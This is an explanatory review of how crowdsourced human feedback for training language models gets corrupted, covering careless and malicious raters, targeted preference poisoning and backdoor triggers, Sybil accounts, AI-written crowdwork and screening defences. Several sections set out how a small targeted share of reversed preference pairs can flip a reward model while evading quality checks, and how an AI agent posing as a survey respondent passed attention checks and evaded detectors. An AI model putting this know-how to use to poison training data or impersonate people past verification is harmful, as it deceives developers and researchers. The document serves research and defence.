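# Poisoned and unreliable crowdsourced feedback in human-in-the-loop learning: attacks, defences and evidence

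## How crowdsourced feedback trains a learning system

In human-in-the-loop learning, a machine-learning system learns from people's judgements. This feedback is crowdsourced when it comes from many people, most of whom the developer never meets. Some are workers paid by an online platform or data vendor to label, rate or compare items. Others are unpaid users of a finished product who give feedback by clicking a button. The word "rater" covers both groups.

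Developers use raters because people easily recognise some qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether a comment is insulting or a summary is faithful. But a system that learns from people's answers also learns their mistakes, and a rater may be tired or in a hurry, or may want the system to behave a certain way. Data poisoning means corrupting part of the training data to change what a system learns.

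A small group of raters can have a large effect on a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, an early relative of ChatGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The feedback affected their preferences more than a hundredfold difference in size did, but such a strong influence is helpful only if the feedback is sound.

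### Labels, pairs and votes

The oldest form of feedback is the class label. A worker looks at a photograph and picks "cat" or "dog" from a list. Usually there is a right answer, and a second person can check it.

Training a language model requires a looser kind of feedback than a single correct answer, because a question can have many acceptable answers. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge. Response A gives about a week, and response B gives about a month. A worker chooses A. The two responses, together with the record "A over B", form a preference pair. The record does not include the worker's reason or how much better A seemed.

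A vote rates a single response. A user who asks about the eggs, receives response B and spots the mistake may click thumbs-down. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documented these buttons in ChatGPT as of May 2023, when a click opened a text box for comments. Users could also request a second response and mark it as better, worse or the same, in effect producing a preference pair without pay.

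### From one answer to a dataset

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the usual process into four steps. Raters rank a model's outputs. The developer then aggregates the rankings, if more than one person judged the same output. The result trains a reward model, which predicts the response that people would prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until its answers score well. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

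In the InstructGPT project, a contractor would have made the egg comparison. OpenAI recruited contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data vendor. It tested how well candidates handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers. Those who passed received training and written instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. A contractor then ranked between four and nine responses to a single prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so "A over B" would have entered the dataset with up to 35 other pairs from the same contractor's ranking.

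Developers can check the quality of feedback at this point by mixing in gold questions, whose answers they already know, or by measuring how often raters agree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a second, unscreened group agreed 77.3% of the time. Since even people with no known reason to lie differ on roughly one comparison in four, a deliberately wrong answer is hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement.

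A rater who disagrees may not have made an error. Coyne distinguishes three roles that developers give to raters, often without saying which. Raters may extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, in which case gold questions are a fair test and the developer may overrule any answer. They may supply evidence about some fact, including what a community finds offensive. Or they may have authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public. Agreement between raters is a sensible measure of quality if they are all applying the same standard, but a poor one if the developer wants to record how opinion divides, since a filter that removes unusual answers would then remove the disagreement the developer set out to collect. Designers of any defence against bad raters therefore have to decide when disagreement counts as error, which is easier for simple factual questions than for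 political ones.

### How answers become a model

A reward model has to turn a pile of choices into scores. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the scores of two responses, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. If the one-week answer scores 2 and the one-month answer scores 1, the gap is 1, exp(-1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

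In training, the reward model assigns scores, the formula turns them into a probability for the choice the rater recorded, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to raise that probability. The adjustment is larger when the model gave the recorded choice a lower probability. With the scores above, a record of "A over B" widens the gap between the scores with a strength of 0.27, the probability the model gave the opposite choice. A record of "B over A" narrows the gap with a strength of 0.73. If the model already ranks this pair correctly, a false record therefore moves it 2.7 times as strongly as a true one.

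In RLHF the reward model then takes the rater's place. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point, because it might otherwise find odd answers that score well for no good reason. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, and no person labelled any of the answers. A rater's judgement about eggs also shifts the scores of answers about leftover rice that no rater saw, and an error in that judgement spreads in the same way.

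Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same preference pairs but, as Coyne notes, omits the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It compares the language model being trained with a frozen copy of itself. A response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the copy, multiplied by a constant. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. This is simpler and requires less computation, but the developer has no separate reward model to check for strange preferences before the language model learns them.

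Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single votes, so it can use a thumbs-down on the one-month answer even if nobody saw the one-week answer. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO scores a response much as DPO does, then compares the score with a reference point that reflects how far the model as a whole has moved from its frozen copy. A thumbs-up pushes the score above that point and a thumbs-down pushes it below. The push is strongest near the reference point and fades on both sides, so a vote that flatly contradicts what the model has learned has little effect, whereas under Bradley-Terry such a record has the most effect. In principle this gives KTO some protection against occasional false votes, but not against false votes that keep arriving before the model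 has settled.

### One rater or several

In older crowdwork, developers commonly paid more than one worker to answer the same question. Amazon Mechanical Turk, for two decades the best-known marketplace for small online tasks, offered this as a setting. According to AWS's *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce*, customers of Amazon's labelling service could have three workers, for example, label each item, and the service combined their answers into one label. AWS advised using more workers for complex jobs and warned that they might make no difference on simple ones.

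If three workers label the same item, each is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Redundancy also helps when one of the three lies, because the other two outvote the liar whenever both are right. Overlapping labels also show which workers are repeatedly in the minority, and statistical methods use these overlaps to estimate each rater's reliability.

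Preference data often has only one label per comparison. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons to save money. A budget for 30,000 judgements buys either 30,000 different comparisons or 10,000 comparisons with three opinions each, and the wider variety usually helps a model more than the extra opinions. Answers rated by users also almost always get only one vote. The thumbs-down on the egg answer, for example, came from a private conversation, so no second user could vote on it.

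When only one rater judges each item, the simplest defence, comparing answers and taking the majority, is impossible. A weaker defence remains because a reward model fits one set of parameters to all the comparisons, so many honest judgements about food safety can partly outweigh a false one. Ouyang and colleagues saw signs of this pooling when they split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for contractors whose data they had trained on, so most of what they learned was common across contractors. But pooling works only where honest data is plentiful. On a rare topic, or for a phrase that appears nowhere else, a single rater may have supplied most of what the model learned about it.

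### Careless, strategic and malicious raters

A careless rater does not pay attention. A strategic rater wants the most money for the least effort, and will guess, copy, hand the task to an AI model or choose whatever answer seems most likely to pass the checks. A malicious rater answers falsely in order to change the result. Careless and strategic raters can both end up as spammers, meaning raters whose answers carry no information about the item, whatever their motive. Malicious raters are adversarial raters, whose answers do carry information because they tend to be the opposite of the correct ones.

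The pattern of rating errors affects training more than the raters' motives do. Suppose nine people in ten would choose the one-week egg answer. With plenty of honest data, a Bradley-Terry model would settle on a gap of about 2.2 between the two answers' scores. If careless raters reverse one record in five at random, the one-week answer wins 74% of the records instead of 90%, and the gap shrinks to about 1.05. The one-week answer still scores higher, and would do so until more than half the records were reversed. A malicious rater can concentrate false records on a single topic. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs with 500 about egg storage, reversing 300 of those 500 would reverse the model's preference on that topic while changing only 0.3% of the data. This would barely affect a check on the average quality of the whole dataset.

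Strategic raters are difficult to handle because they adapt to the defences. If a platform pays for agreement, they have a reason to guess the majority answer instead of examining the item. Their errors can then be correlated even if they don't coordinate, which violates the independence assumption in the three-worker calculation.

### What a threat model has to specify

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Two studies can report opposite conclusions about the same defence because they assumed different attackers.

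An attacker may want to make the system worse at everything, or to change its behaviour on a chosen target, such as making it praise one company. A backdoor is an extreme kind of targeted attack, in which the hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. General attacks usually take more false data, and the developer is more likely to notice them because the system does worse on ordinary tests.

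Attackers may know almost nothing about the system or everything about it. An ordinary user sees only the product, while a worker has also read the instructions and may learn to recognise the gold questions. Researchers often assume that the attacker fully knows the aggregation method, or even the other raters' answers. This assumption is reasonable for finding the worst case, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often such an attack would succeed.

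Attackers also differ in whether they can write prompts. An attacker who can only rate must work with the prompts and responses provided, while one who can also write prompts can choose the topic and place a trigger in the text. In the InstructGPT project, OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts but did not rank responses, while contractors ranked responses and also wrote some prompts and model answers. A chatbot user with a thumbs-up button both writes the prompt and votes on the reply.

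The last dimension is the share of the data that an attacker's accounts supply. If the 40 or so InstructGPT contractors had divided the ranking evenly, each would have supplied 2.5% of it, a large share for one person. On an open platform each account's share is tiny, so an attacker would need many accounts, known as Sybil identities. Limits per account do not prevent this. Ouyang and colleagues used at most 200 prompts from any one user ID, but a person with fifty IDs could supply up to 10,000. It is also hard to tell whether several accounts belong to one person. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) recalls from her years as a worker and organiser on Mechanical Turk that security checks could ban people who shared an internet address, including members of one household.

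### Who supplies the feedback now

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, after shutting out new customers on 30 July. It gave no reason for the closure beyond an "assessment" of its services. The marketplace opened in 2005 and paid a few cents for a typical task. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reports that it had more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but that figure comes from Amazon's own documentation and is not a recent count.

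Mechanical Turk's closure matters for the evidence as well as the workers. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) notes that the platform supplied researchers as well as AI projects. Most crowdwork experiments took place there. What they found about how people respond to checks and payments may well hold elsewhere, but their error rates describe a particular pool of anonymous, poorly paid workers on a platform that no longer exists.

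AI developers had largely moved away from Mechanical Turk before Amazon retired it. They now tend to rely on specialised vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which offer vetted experts for difficult judgements, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Another vendor, Mercor, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025 and has had OpenAI and Anthropic as clients. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor pays some specialists up to $250 an hour and requires time-tracking software, partly to catch contractors who use AI to do the reviewing.

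Vendors change the threat model. The news site Bianet reported in October 2026 that applicants to Mercor face a video interview with an AI system, and that the company claims to accept only 1% to 2% of its talent pool. Such screening probably makes it harder for one person to run dozens of accounts, but it does less to prevent carelessness. One contractor told Bianet that a client had sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over, while the number of people on the project tripled. This is one person's account, given under a changed name, but such conditions might lead a conscientious expert to start skimming. Expert work is also harder to check, because a second opinion on a legal or medical answer costs as much as the first.

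Users are the other large source of feedback, and they are not interviewed. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, along with additional comparison data, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely to hallucinate than GPT-3.5. Users can open an account in minutes, and they have no wages to lose or contract to break.

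## Careless, dishonest and AI-written answers

A worker who receives a fixed sum per task earns more per hour by answering faster, even if the answers get worse. Much bad feedback therefore comes from workers who aren't trying to change the model.

The simplest shortcut in a comparison task is to click at random. If one worker in five does this on the egg question, the one-week answer wins 82% of the records instead of 90%. Like other random errors, these clicks weaken the recorded preference without reversing it.

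Other workers give the same answer every time, such as choosing the response on the left. This does the same damage as random clicking if the software shuffles the two responses. But if the newer model's response is always on the left, workers who always choose that side will vote for the newer model every time, and the developer may wrongly conclude that it is better.

### What flawed work looks like

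Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, counted how many crowdworkers failed to answer a survey properly. They posted the 34-question survey on CrowdFlower, a service that passed tasks on to other crowdwork sites, and paid 1,000 workers 20 cents each. They included two easy questions to check whether workers were reading, and seven that asked for written answers, mostly about tasks the worker had recently finished. Only 335 workers answered everything properly. Five experts read the other 665 workers' answers and sorted these workers into five types, sometimes placing one worker in two.

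More than 70% of the 665 were fast deceivers or rule breakers. Fast deceivers typed gibberish or pasted the same text into several boxes. Rule breakers gave real but incomplete answers, such as three keywords where the survey asked for five. About 13% were smart deceivers, who followed the required format but gave nonsense answers, such as "one, two, three" as keywords for a task. Over 6%, whom Gadiraju and colleagues call "gold standard preys", gave good answers but failed one of the easy questions. Around 2.5% were ineligible because they hadn't completed the five tasks the survey required, and some of them wrote that this was their first.

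These shares exclude the 335 good workers, so smart deceivers were about 9% of all 1,000 workers. Lying about eligibility is probably much more common than the share of ineligible workers suggests, because that share includes only people who gave themselves away. Someone who falsely claims to be a nurse and then answers like everybody else would not be counted.

The word "deceiver" also implies an intention to deceive, which Gadiraju and colleagues acknowledge can't be determined from a response. The experts judged only the texts, and a rule breaker may have misread the question or struggled with the English.

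Fatigue seems to explain less than one might expect. Among workers who began with an acceptable written answer and later slipped, more than 30% slipped on the second of seven answers, when they were unlikely to be exhausted. About another 30% slipped on the fourth, where questions about a second task began. The first question required only a task's title and the second a description, and bad workers' answers generally got worse as the required effort rose. But everyone saw the questions in the same order, so the experiment can't separate tiredness from a dislike of harder questions. Eight hours of labelling might also produce a different pattern.

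### One person behind several accounts

The psychologist Leib Litman studied Mechanical Turk respondents between 2018 and 2023 and concluded that those with poor records were probably human, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Researchers had at first suspected that software was producing many of the nonsensical answers.

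Some of these people use more than one account. In *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research*, Moss describes click farms, where people fill in surveys in bulk, and a trade in rented accounts. A rented account comes with someone else's work history, which makes eligibility rules based on past work useless. Moss also puts the share of unusable online survey responses at roughly 40%, but he writes for CloudResearch, which sells access to screened participants and benefits if customers think the problem is large.

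Extra accounts do harm even if their owner wants only extra pay. If one person holds two of the three accounts that label an item and answers the same way on both, that person decides the majority label. If each worker is right 80% of the time, the majority label's accuracy falls from about 90% to 80%.

### Bad tasks produce bad answers

Employers cause some of these problems. Gaskell reports in *AI in Surveys* that many participants who used AI blamed unclear instructions or overwhelming questions. The contractor who told Bianet about shorter task times and unpaid overruns faced similar pressure, since a careful answer could cost the worker money.

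Gadiraju and colleagues tried to rule out bad task design as the explanation for their results by inviting workers to rate the job. The 686 who did so gave the instructions 4.1 out of 5 and the pay 3.8. These ratings are only mildly reassuring, because rating was optional and the most annoyed workers may not have responded.

An employer can often tell whether the question or the worker is at fault by comparing answers across workers and questions. If many otherwise reliable workers fail the same question, the question is probably unclear. If one worker fails questions that nearly everyone else answers correctly, the worker is the problem. An employer who skips this comparison and removes everyone who gives a bad answer punishes workers for the employer's own mistakes and leaves the unclear questions in place.

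### How many workers use AI

Since the release of ChatGPT, workers in a hurry have been able to submit AI-written answers, a better option for them than gibberish. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure how many workers do this. Around 1 June 2023 they paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words, which is tedious for people and easy for a language model.

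General-purpose detectors worked poorly on such texts. One recognised only six of ten summaries the researchers had made with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier. The training data were summaries that workers had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed, and 320 summaries that the researchers generated. The classifier correctly labelled 99% of a held-out set.

The researchers then ran the classifier on 46 new summaries from 44 workers. It rated 21 of them (46%) as more likely than not to be synthetic. At a cut-off of 98% probability, the count fell to 15 (33%). The often-quoted range of 33% to 46% therefore reflects two cut-offs. The sampling error is larger than that range, with the 95% confidence intervals around the two figures together running from 20% to 61%.

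Keystroke records supported the classifier's labels. Five workers typed their whole summary, and the classifier labelled all five summaries as human-written. Among 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, it labelled ten as synthetic, which is consistent with workers pasting from a chatbot. The researchers estimated the pay at $15 an hour, so very low pay alone doesn't explain the result.

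A larger experiment tested whether employers can prevent this. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the same job to 720 people on Prolific, a platform that specialises in research participants. Some saw a direct request not to use AI, some saw a vaguer request to use their own words, and some saw neither. The researchers also made AI harder to use for some participants by showing the abstract as an image or blocking copy and paste.

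The estimated rate of AI use was 27.6% with no request or obstacle, 24.0% with a direct request alone, and 15.9% with both a direct request and the image. The vaguer request had no clear effect. When asked afterwards, only 11 of the 31 people whom strict behavioural signs identified as AI users admitted it, so self-reports were a poor substitute for detection. Blocking copy and paste has the drawback of removing one of the best signs that someone has used a chatbot.

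Later estimates vary widely, partly because they count different things. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, studied AI use in written survey answers, and Zulkey (2024) reports that a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted text. One answer included "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But copying alone is weak evidence of AI use. In an earlier Prolific sample, Veselovsky and colleagues' classifier labelled as synthetic only 55% of the summaries from workers who had copied text.

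Respondents can also hand a whole survey to an AI agent, a program that operates the web browser itself, instead of asking a chatbot for help with one answer. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured this using a human baseline, which most earlier work lacked. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, and kept the five that agents often failed and people almost never did. These included checks for unnatural typing patterns and hidden instructions that only software would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five.

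The failure rate online ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% among 100 respondents from Mechanical Turk, and was between 8.6% and 19.6% on the other five platforms. Some of those who failed were probably people pasting text, so the failure rate is not a direct measure of how many were agents. Mechanical Turk respondents rated the use of AI in surveys as far more ethical than the people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded the suspect answers.

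Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a more reassuring study, which flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific paid for that study, built its detector and benefits commercially from the result. Still, both studies found that AI use varied greatly by supplier, so no single rate applies to all crowdwork.

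### An AI respondent that passes attention checks

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS), tested how well the usual checks would catch an AI agent. He built a program that uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to complete surveys as an invented person with a fixed age, education and home state. The program took each of 20 attention checks 300 times, as a new person each time. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

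Westwood also tried to expose AI with tasks that few people can do, such as writing code in an old programming language. The program declined 97.7% of them. Adding one sentence to its instructions could also slant its answers. When asked to name America's main military rival, it answered China 86.3% of the time, but only 11.7% of the time after Westwood told it never to answer negatively about China. A bored worker or someone with a political aim could therefore use the same tool.

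Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing a survey is easier than staying on a real platform undetected, because platforms also check identities, devices and behaviour over many surveys. Westwood didn't test the latter, and he withheld his code, so others can't repeat the work exactly. PNAS rejected the reply. The distinction is sound, although one author of the reply works for Prolific and another has advised the company.

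Zhang and colleagues' results partly support both sides. They gave commercial agents an extended version of Westwood's instructions, and their tests caught every agent that worked without human help. This experiment did not test Westwood's own program, which imitates human typing. They also asked an expert who knew all the tests to design an agent that would evade them. The tests never caught that agent, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

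Those costs would stop most people from cheating for pay. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) describes the people who deploy such agents as participants trying to earn a few dollars. But a cost of $6.23 would hardly matter to an expert earning up to $250 an hour from a data vendor, or to someone willing to spend money to change a result. Identity checks and supervision probably protect well-paid feedback better than the cost of running an agent does.

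### Why copied answers are worse than independent mistakes

An AI-written answer can be better than the one the worker would have given. In the prevention experiment, summaries that the classifier labelled synthetic kept 40.1% of the essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for those it labelled human. AI use might not matter to a developer who only wants correct labels, but it misleads one who wants to know what people prefer, because even a sensible AI-written answer is wrongly recorded as a person's preference.

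Copying does more damage when several workers use the same model. Suppose nine workers label an item, each is right 80% of the time, and they err independently. Their majority is right about 98% of the time. If all nine instead paste an answer from one model that is also right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the employer gains nothing by paying for the other eight answers. Even if just four of the nine use the model and the other five work alone, the majority is right only 87% of the time.

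When workers copy from one model, the employer also loses disagreement as a warning. If there are only two options, three independent workers with these error rates agree on a wrong answer less than 1% of the time, so disagreement points to the difficult items. Three workers who copy from one model agree on a wrong answer 20% of the time. A quality check that rewards agreement would rate those answers as especially reliable, and might rank the copiers above an honest worker who noticed the mistake.

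Copying from a chatbot also removes the partial protection that pooling gives preference data with only one label per comparison. If the chatbot tends to favour long or flattering responses, everyone who copies from it pushes the scores in the same direction, and collecting more data doesn't correct the bias.

There is good evidence that AI-written answers resemble one another. In the prevention experiment, the synthetic summaries scored 45.6% on a measure of text similarity, and the human ones scored 27.1%. Rilla and colleagues add that language models overrepresent the norms of rich Western countries, so copied answers can hide real differences even in a diverse group of workers. These findings concern written text, however. None of these experiments measured how often workers use AI to choose between two responses, and a text classifier can't detect that use because the choice produces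 only a click.

### Spam at a data vendor

Evidence from commercial AI training is thinner and comes mostly from leaks. In June 2025 the business magazine Inc. reported on internal documents from Scale AI, the vendor that had helped recruit contractors for InstructGPT. The documents concerned "Bulba Experts", a programme meant to supply subject specialists to train Google's AI systems. According to Futurism's summary of the report, contributors flooded the programme with spam during 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents described gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes", and many of the spammers still received their pay.

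Scale AI told Inc. that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company's safeguards detected and removed spam before any work reached customers. Both accounts could be partly true, since a vendor can pay for spam and still filter it out. The public evidence doesn't show how much spam, if any, got into Google's training data, or whether it affected a model.

Vendors can also ban workers by mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes project files that Scale AI had left open to anyone with the link. Some files labelled workers as cheats, while others listed workers the company had wrongly banned. The number of banned accounts is therefore an unreliable measure of how many workers were dishonest.

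### Sincere answers with no opinion behind them

An honest, attentive rater can still have no opinion to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions months apart and found that many had changed almost at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People without an opinion give them out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

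In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the same thing happens in feedback for language models. They searched two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for pairs of scores that one rater had given to the same or very similar material on a 100-point scale. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% were.

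In the clearest cases, a rater gave identical material different scores. One rater in PRISM scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 such cases and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. For example, a neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model could look balanced one day and evasive the next. The distinction depends on the researchers' own view of which material deserves an opinion, so the repeated scores are stronger evidence than the labels.

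Wording also affected the scores. PluriHarms contains two versions of a request for help to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one rater gave the first a harm score of 100 and the second a score of 0. Across pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the scores differed by more than 30 points.

These errors fell more in one direction than the other, so a large dataset would not average them out. The more consistent half of the raters scored the prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the prompts.

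The new verdicts were not clearly better. The filter plausibly removes noise, since a person who scores identical material 10 and then 100 hasn't expressed a stable minority view. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so the filter doesn't obviously exclude one social group.

But it does exclude lenient raters more than strict ones, and part of that may be an artefact of the scale. A rater who scores nearly everything above 90 can't produce a 15-point difference, so they will look consistent automatically, as will a careless worker who drags the slider to the top every time. A lenient rater who uses the middle of the scale has room to vary in both directions. Also, 392 of the 673 PluriHarms pairs contained prompts that the researchers judged to differ in harm, so some of the large gaps there could reflect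 careful reading.

The filter therefore probably removes both noise and real tolerance, but nobody has measured how much of each. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would improve a reward model. Showing raters the same items twice would be a fairer test, because a person who calls a prompt harmless both times has a view worth keeping, even if most others disagree. Most preference datasets don't allow this check because raters rarely see the same output twice.

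## Screening workers and checking their answers

An employer can choose who may do the work and check their answers before combining them. Most of these defences are small tests with a pass mark, and wherever that mark is set, some bad workers will pass and some good ones will fail.

### The two errors of a pass mark

Suppose an employer gives each applicant ten gold questions with two choices each and requires eight correct answers. Of the 1,024 equally likely sets of guesses, 56 contain at least eight correct answers, so a guesser passes 5.5% of the time. A worker who is right 85% of the time fails about 18% of the time. If 20 of 100 applicants guess and the other 80 are right 85% of the time, the test rejects about 19 guessers and about 14 good workers.

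A longer test can reduce both errors. With twenty questions and a pass mark of fifteen, guessers pass 2.1% of the time and good workers fail 6.7% of the time. But the employer pays for more answers it already has.

These figures assume that each person takes the test once. Someone who guesses on 20 accounts has about a two in three chance of passing on at least one.

They also assume that workers treat gold questions like any others. A worker who recognises the gold questions can answer those carefully and the rest however they like. An adversarial rater with a narrow target doesn't need to recognise them. In the earlier example of a poisoned dataset, egg storage accounted for 0.5% of the pairs. Ten gold questions drawn at random from that dataset would include one on egg storage only about 5% of the time, and an attacker who got only that one wrong would still score nine out of ten.

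### Testing and training workers

A qualification test measures whether an applicant can do the task. It screens out people who lack the skill or the language, along with most guessers, but not people who pass and then stop trying or who pay someone more capable to take it.

Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015), in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, compared such tests with other strategies on Mechanical Turk. They tested 34 combinations of task and strategy, each with 40 workers who judged 50 items apiece, for a total of 68,000 judgements. Depending on the task, workers estimated the number of people in a photograph, rated how positive a tweet was, picked the odd word out of a list or judged a tweet's credibility. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

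Some workers first had to answer four of five questions about a university-level English text correctly. Others studied worked examples and then had to get eight of ten practice items right. Both the screening and the training improved the results. On the harder tasks, accuracy ranged from 55% to 80% without any intervention, and from 65% to 90% with screening or training. Bonuses added little once workers had passed these tests.

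The improvement was modest by Cramér's V, a standard measure of effect size that runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Across the three easier tasks, V calculated from the published test statistics is about 0.08 when the majority of workers' answers is treated as correct, and 0.05 when the expert answer is. Screening and training therefore seem to have increased workers' agreement with one another more than their agreement with experts.

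The experiment also can't show how much workers learned from the training, because the training screened out those who failed the practice items before they reached the real task.

### Reputation thresholds

A reputation threshold restricts a task to workers with a certain record, typically at least 100 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate. It measures whether past employers were satisfied enough to accept the work, and it costs the new employer almost nothing.

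Two experiments on Mechanical Turk, published in 2014, made a strong case for screening workers by reputation. In the first, 458 workers with approval ratings above 95% and 236 with lower ratings filled in personality questionnaires. Among those given three attention checks, 2.6% of the high-reputation workers failed at least one, compared with 33.9% of the low-reputation workers. One check asked whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television, and 16.4% of the low-reputation group said they had. Adding attention checks did not improve the high-reputation workers' data, and the researchers concluded that a good reputation was enough to ensure good data.

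The second experiment gives some reason for doubt. The researchers replaced the familiar attention checks with new ones, and the share of high-reputation workers who passed every check fell to 80% among those with long records and 71% among those with short ones. The new checks were probably harder, but some workers may have passed the old ones because they had seen them before. In ten days the researchers could find only 30 low-reputation workers, either because bad workers had left the platform or because employers were approving nearly everything.

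Later evidence supports the second explanation. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* notes that academic researchers usually have to pay everyone who finishes a study, so an account that produces bad data can keep a clean record. People also get round the threshold by renting accounts. The Association for Psychological Science reports that Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs.

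Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, showed how little the threshold had come to mean. They recruited 2,729 people from five sources for an eight-minute survey. On Mechanical Turk, CloudResearch and Prolific, they required at least 100 past tasks and 95% approval. They called a respondent high-quality if the person

- passed at least four of five attention checks,
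- took at least three minutes,
- had a unique account, internet address and location,
- wrote nothing meaningless in the comment box, and
- did not describe their own data as poor.

| Source | High-quality respondents | Cost of each one |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 68% | $1.90 |
| CloudResearch | 62% | $2.00 |
| Qualtrics | 53% | $8.17 |
| Psychology students | 53% | course credit |
| Mechanical Turk | 26% | $4.36 |

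The CloudResearch result is especially informative because those respondents were also Mechanical Turk workers. CloudResearch had filtered them with its own list of approved workers and blocked duplicate internet addresses and suspicious locations. Blocking locations automatically accounted for part of the improvement, since the definition of high quality also counted locations. But the filtered workers also did better on other measures. After watching a short video, 82% could identify its content, compared with 52% of ordinary Mechanical Turk respondents. Their answers to a repeated question correlated at 0.87, compared with 0.54 for the ordinary respondents.

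Commercial interests complicate some of the other comparisons. *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, by Peer, Rothschild and colleagues, compared five suppliers in two studies with about 4,000 participants. Prolific, whose staff co-wrote the paper, highlights differences in attention, comprehension and honesty. Douglas and colleagues, who took no money from any platform, report that CloudResearch objected to the first study because the researchers had switched off many of its filters, and that the Prolific team then added a second study with the filters on.

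A more recent comparison, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), found an even wider gap. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk, all with approval ratings above 98%. They suspected AI use in 8% of the Prolific responses and 84% of the Mechanical Turk ones. None of the Prolific respondents had closely related internet addresses, but about 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents did, which suggests that some of them were working together or were the same person. The samples were small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. An approval rating evidently means little unless the platform also controls who gets an account and how employers award approvals.

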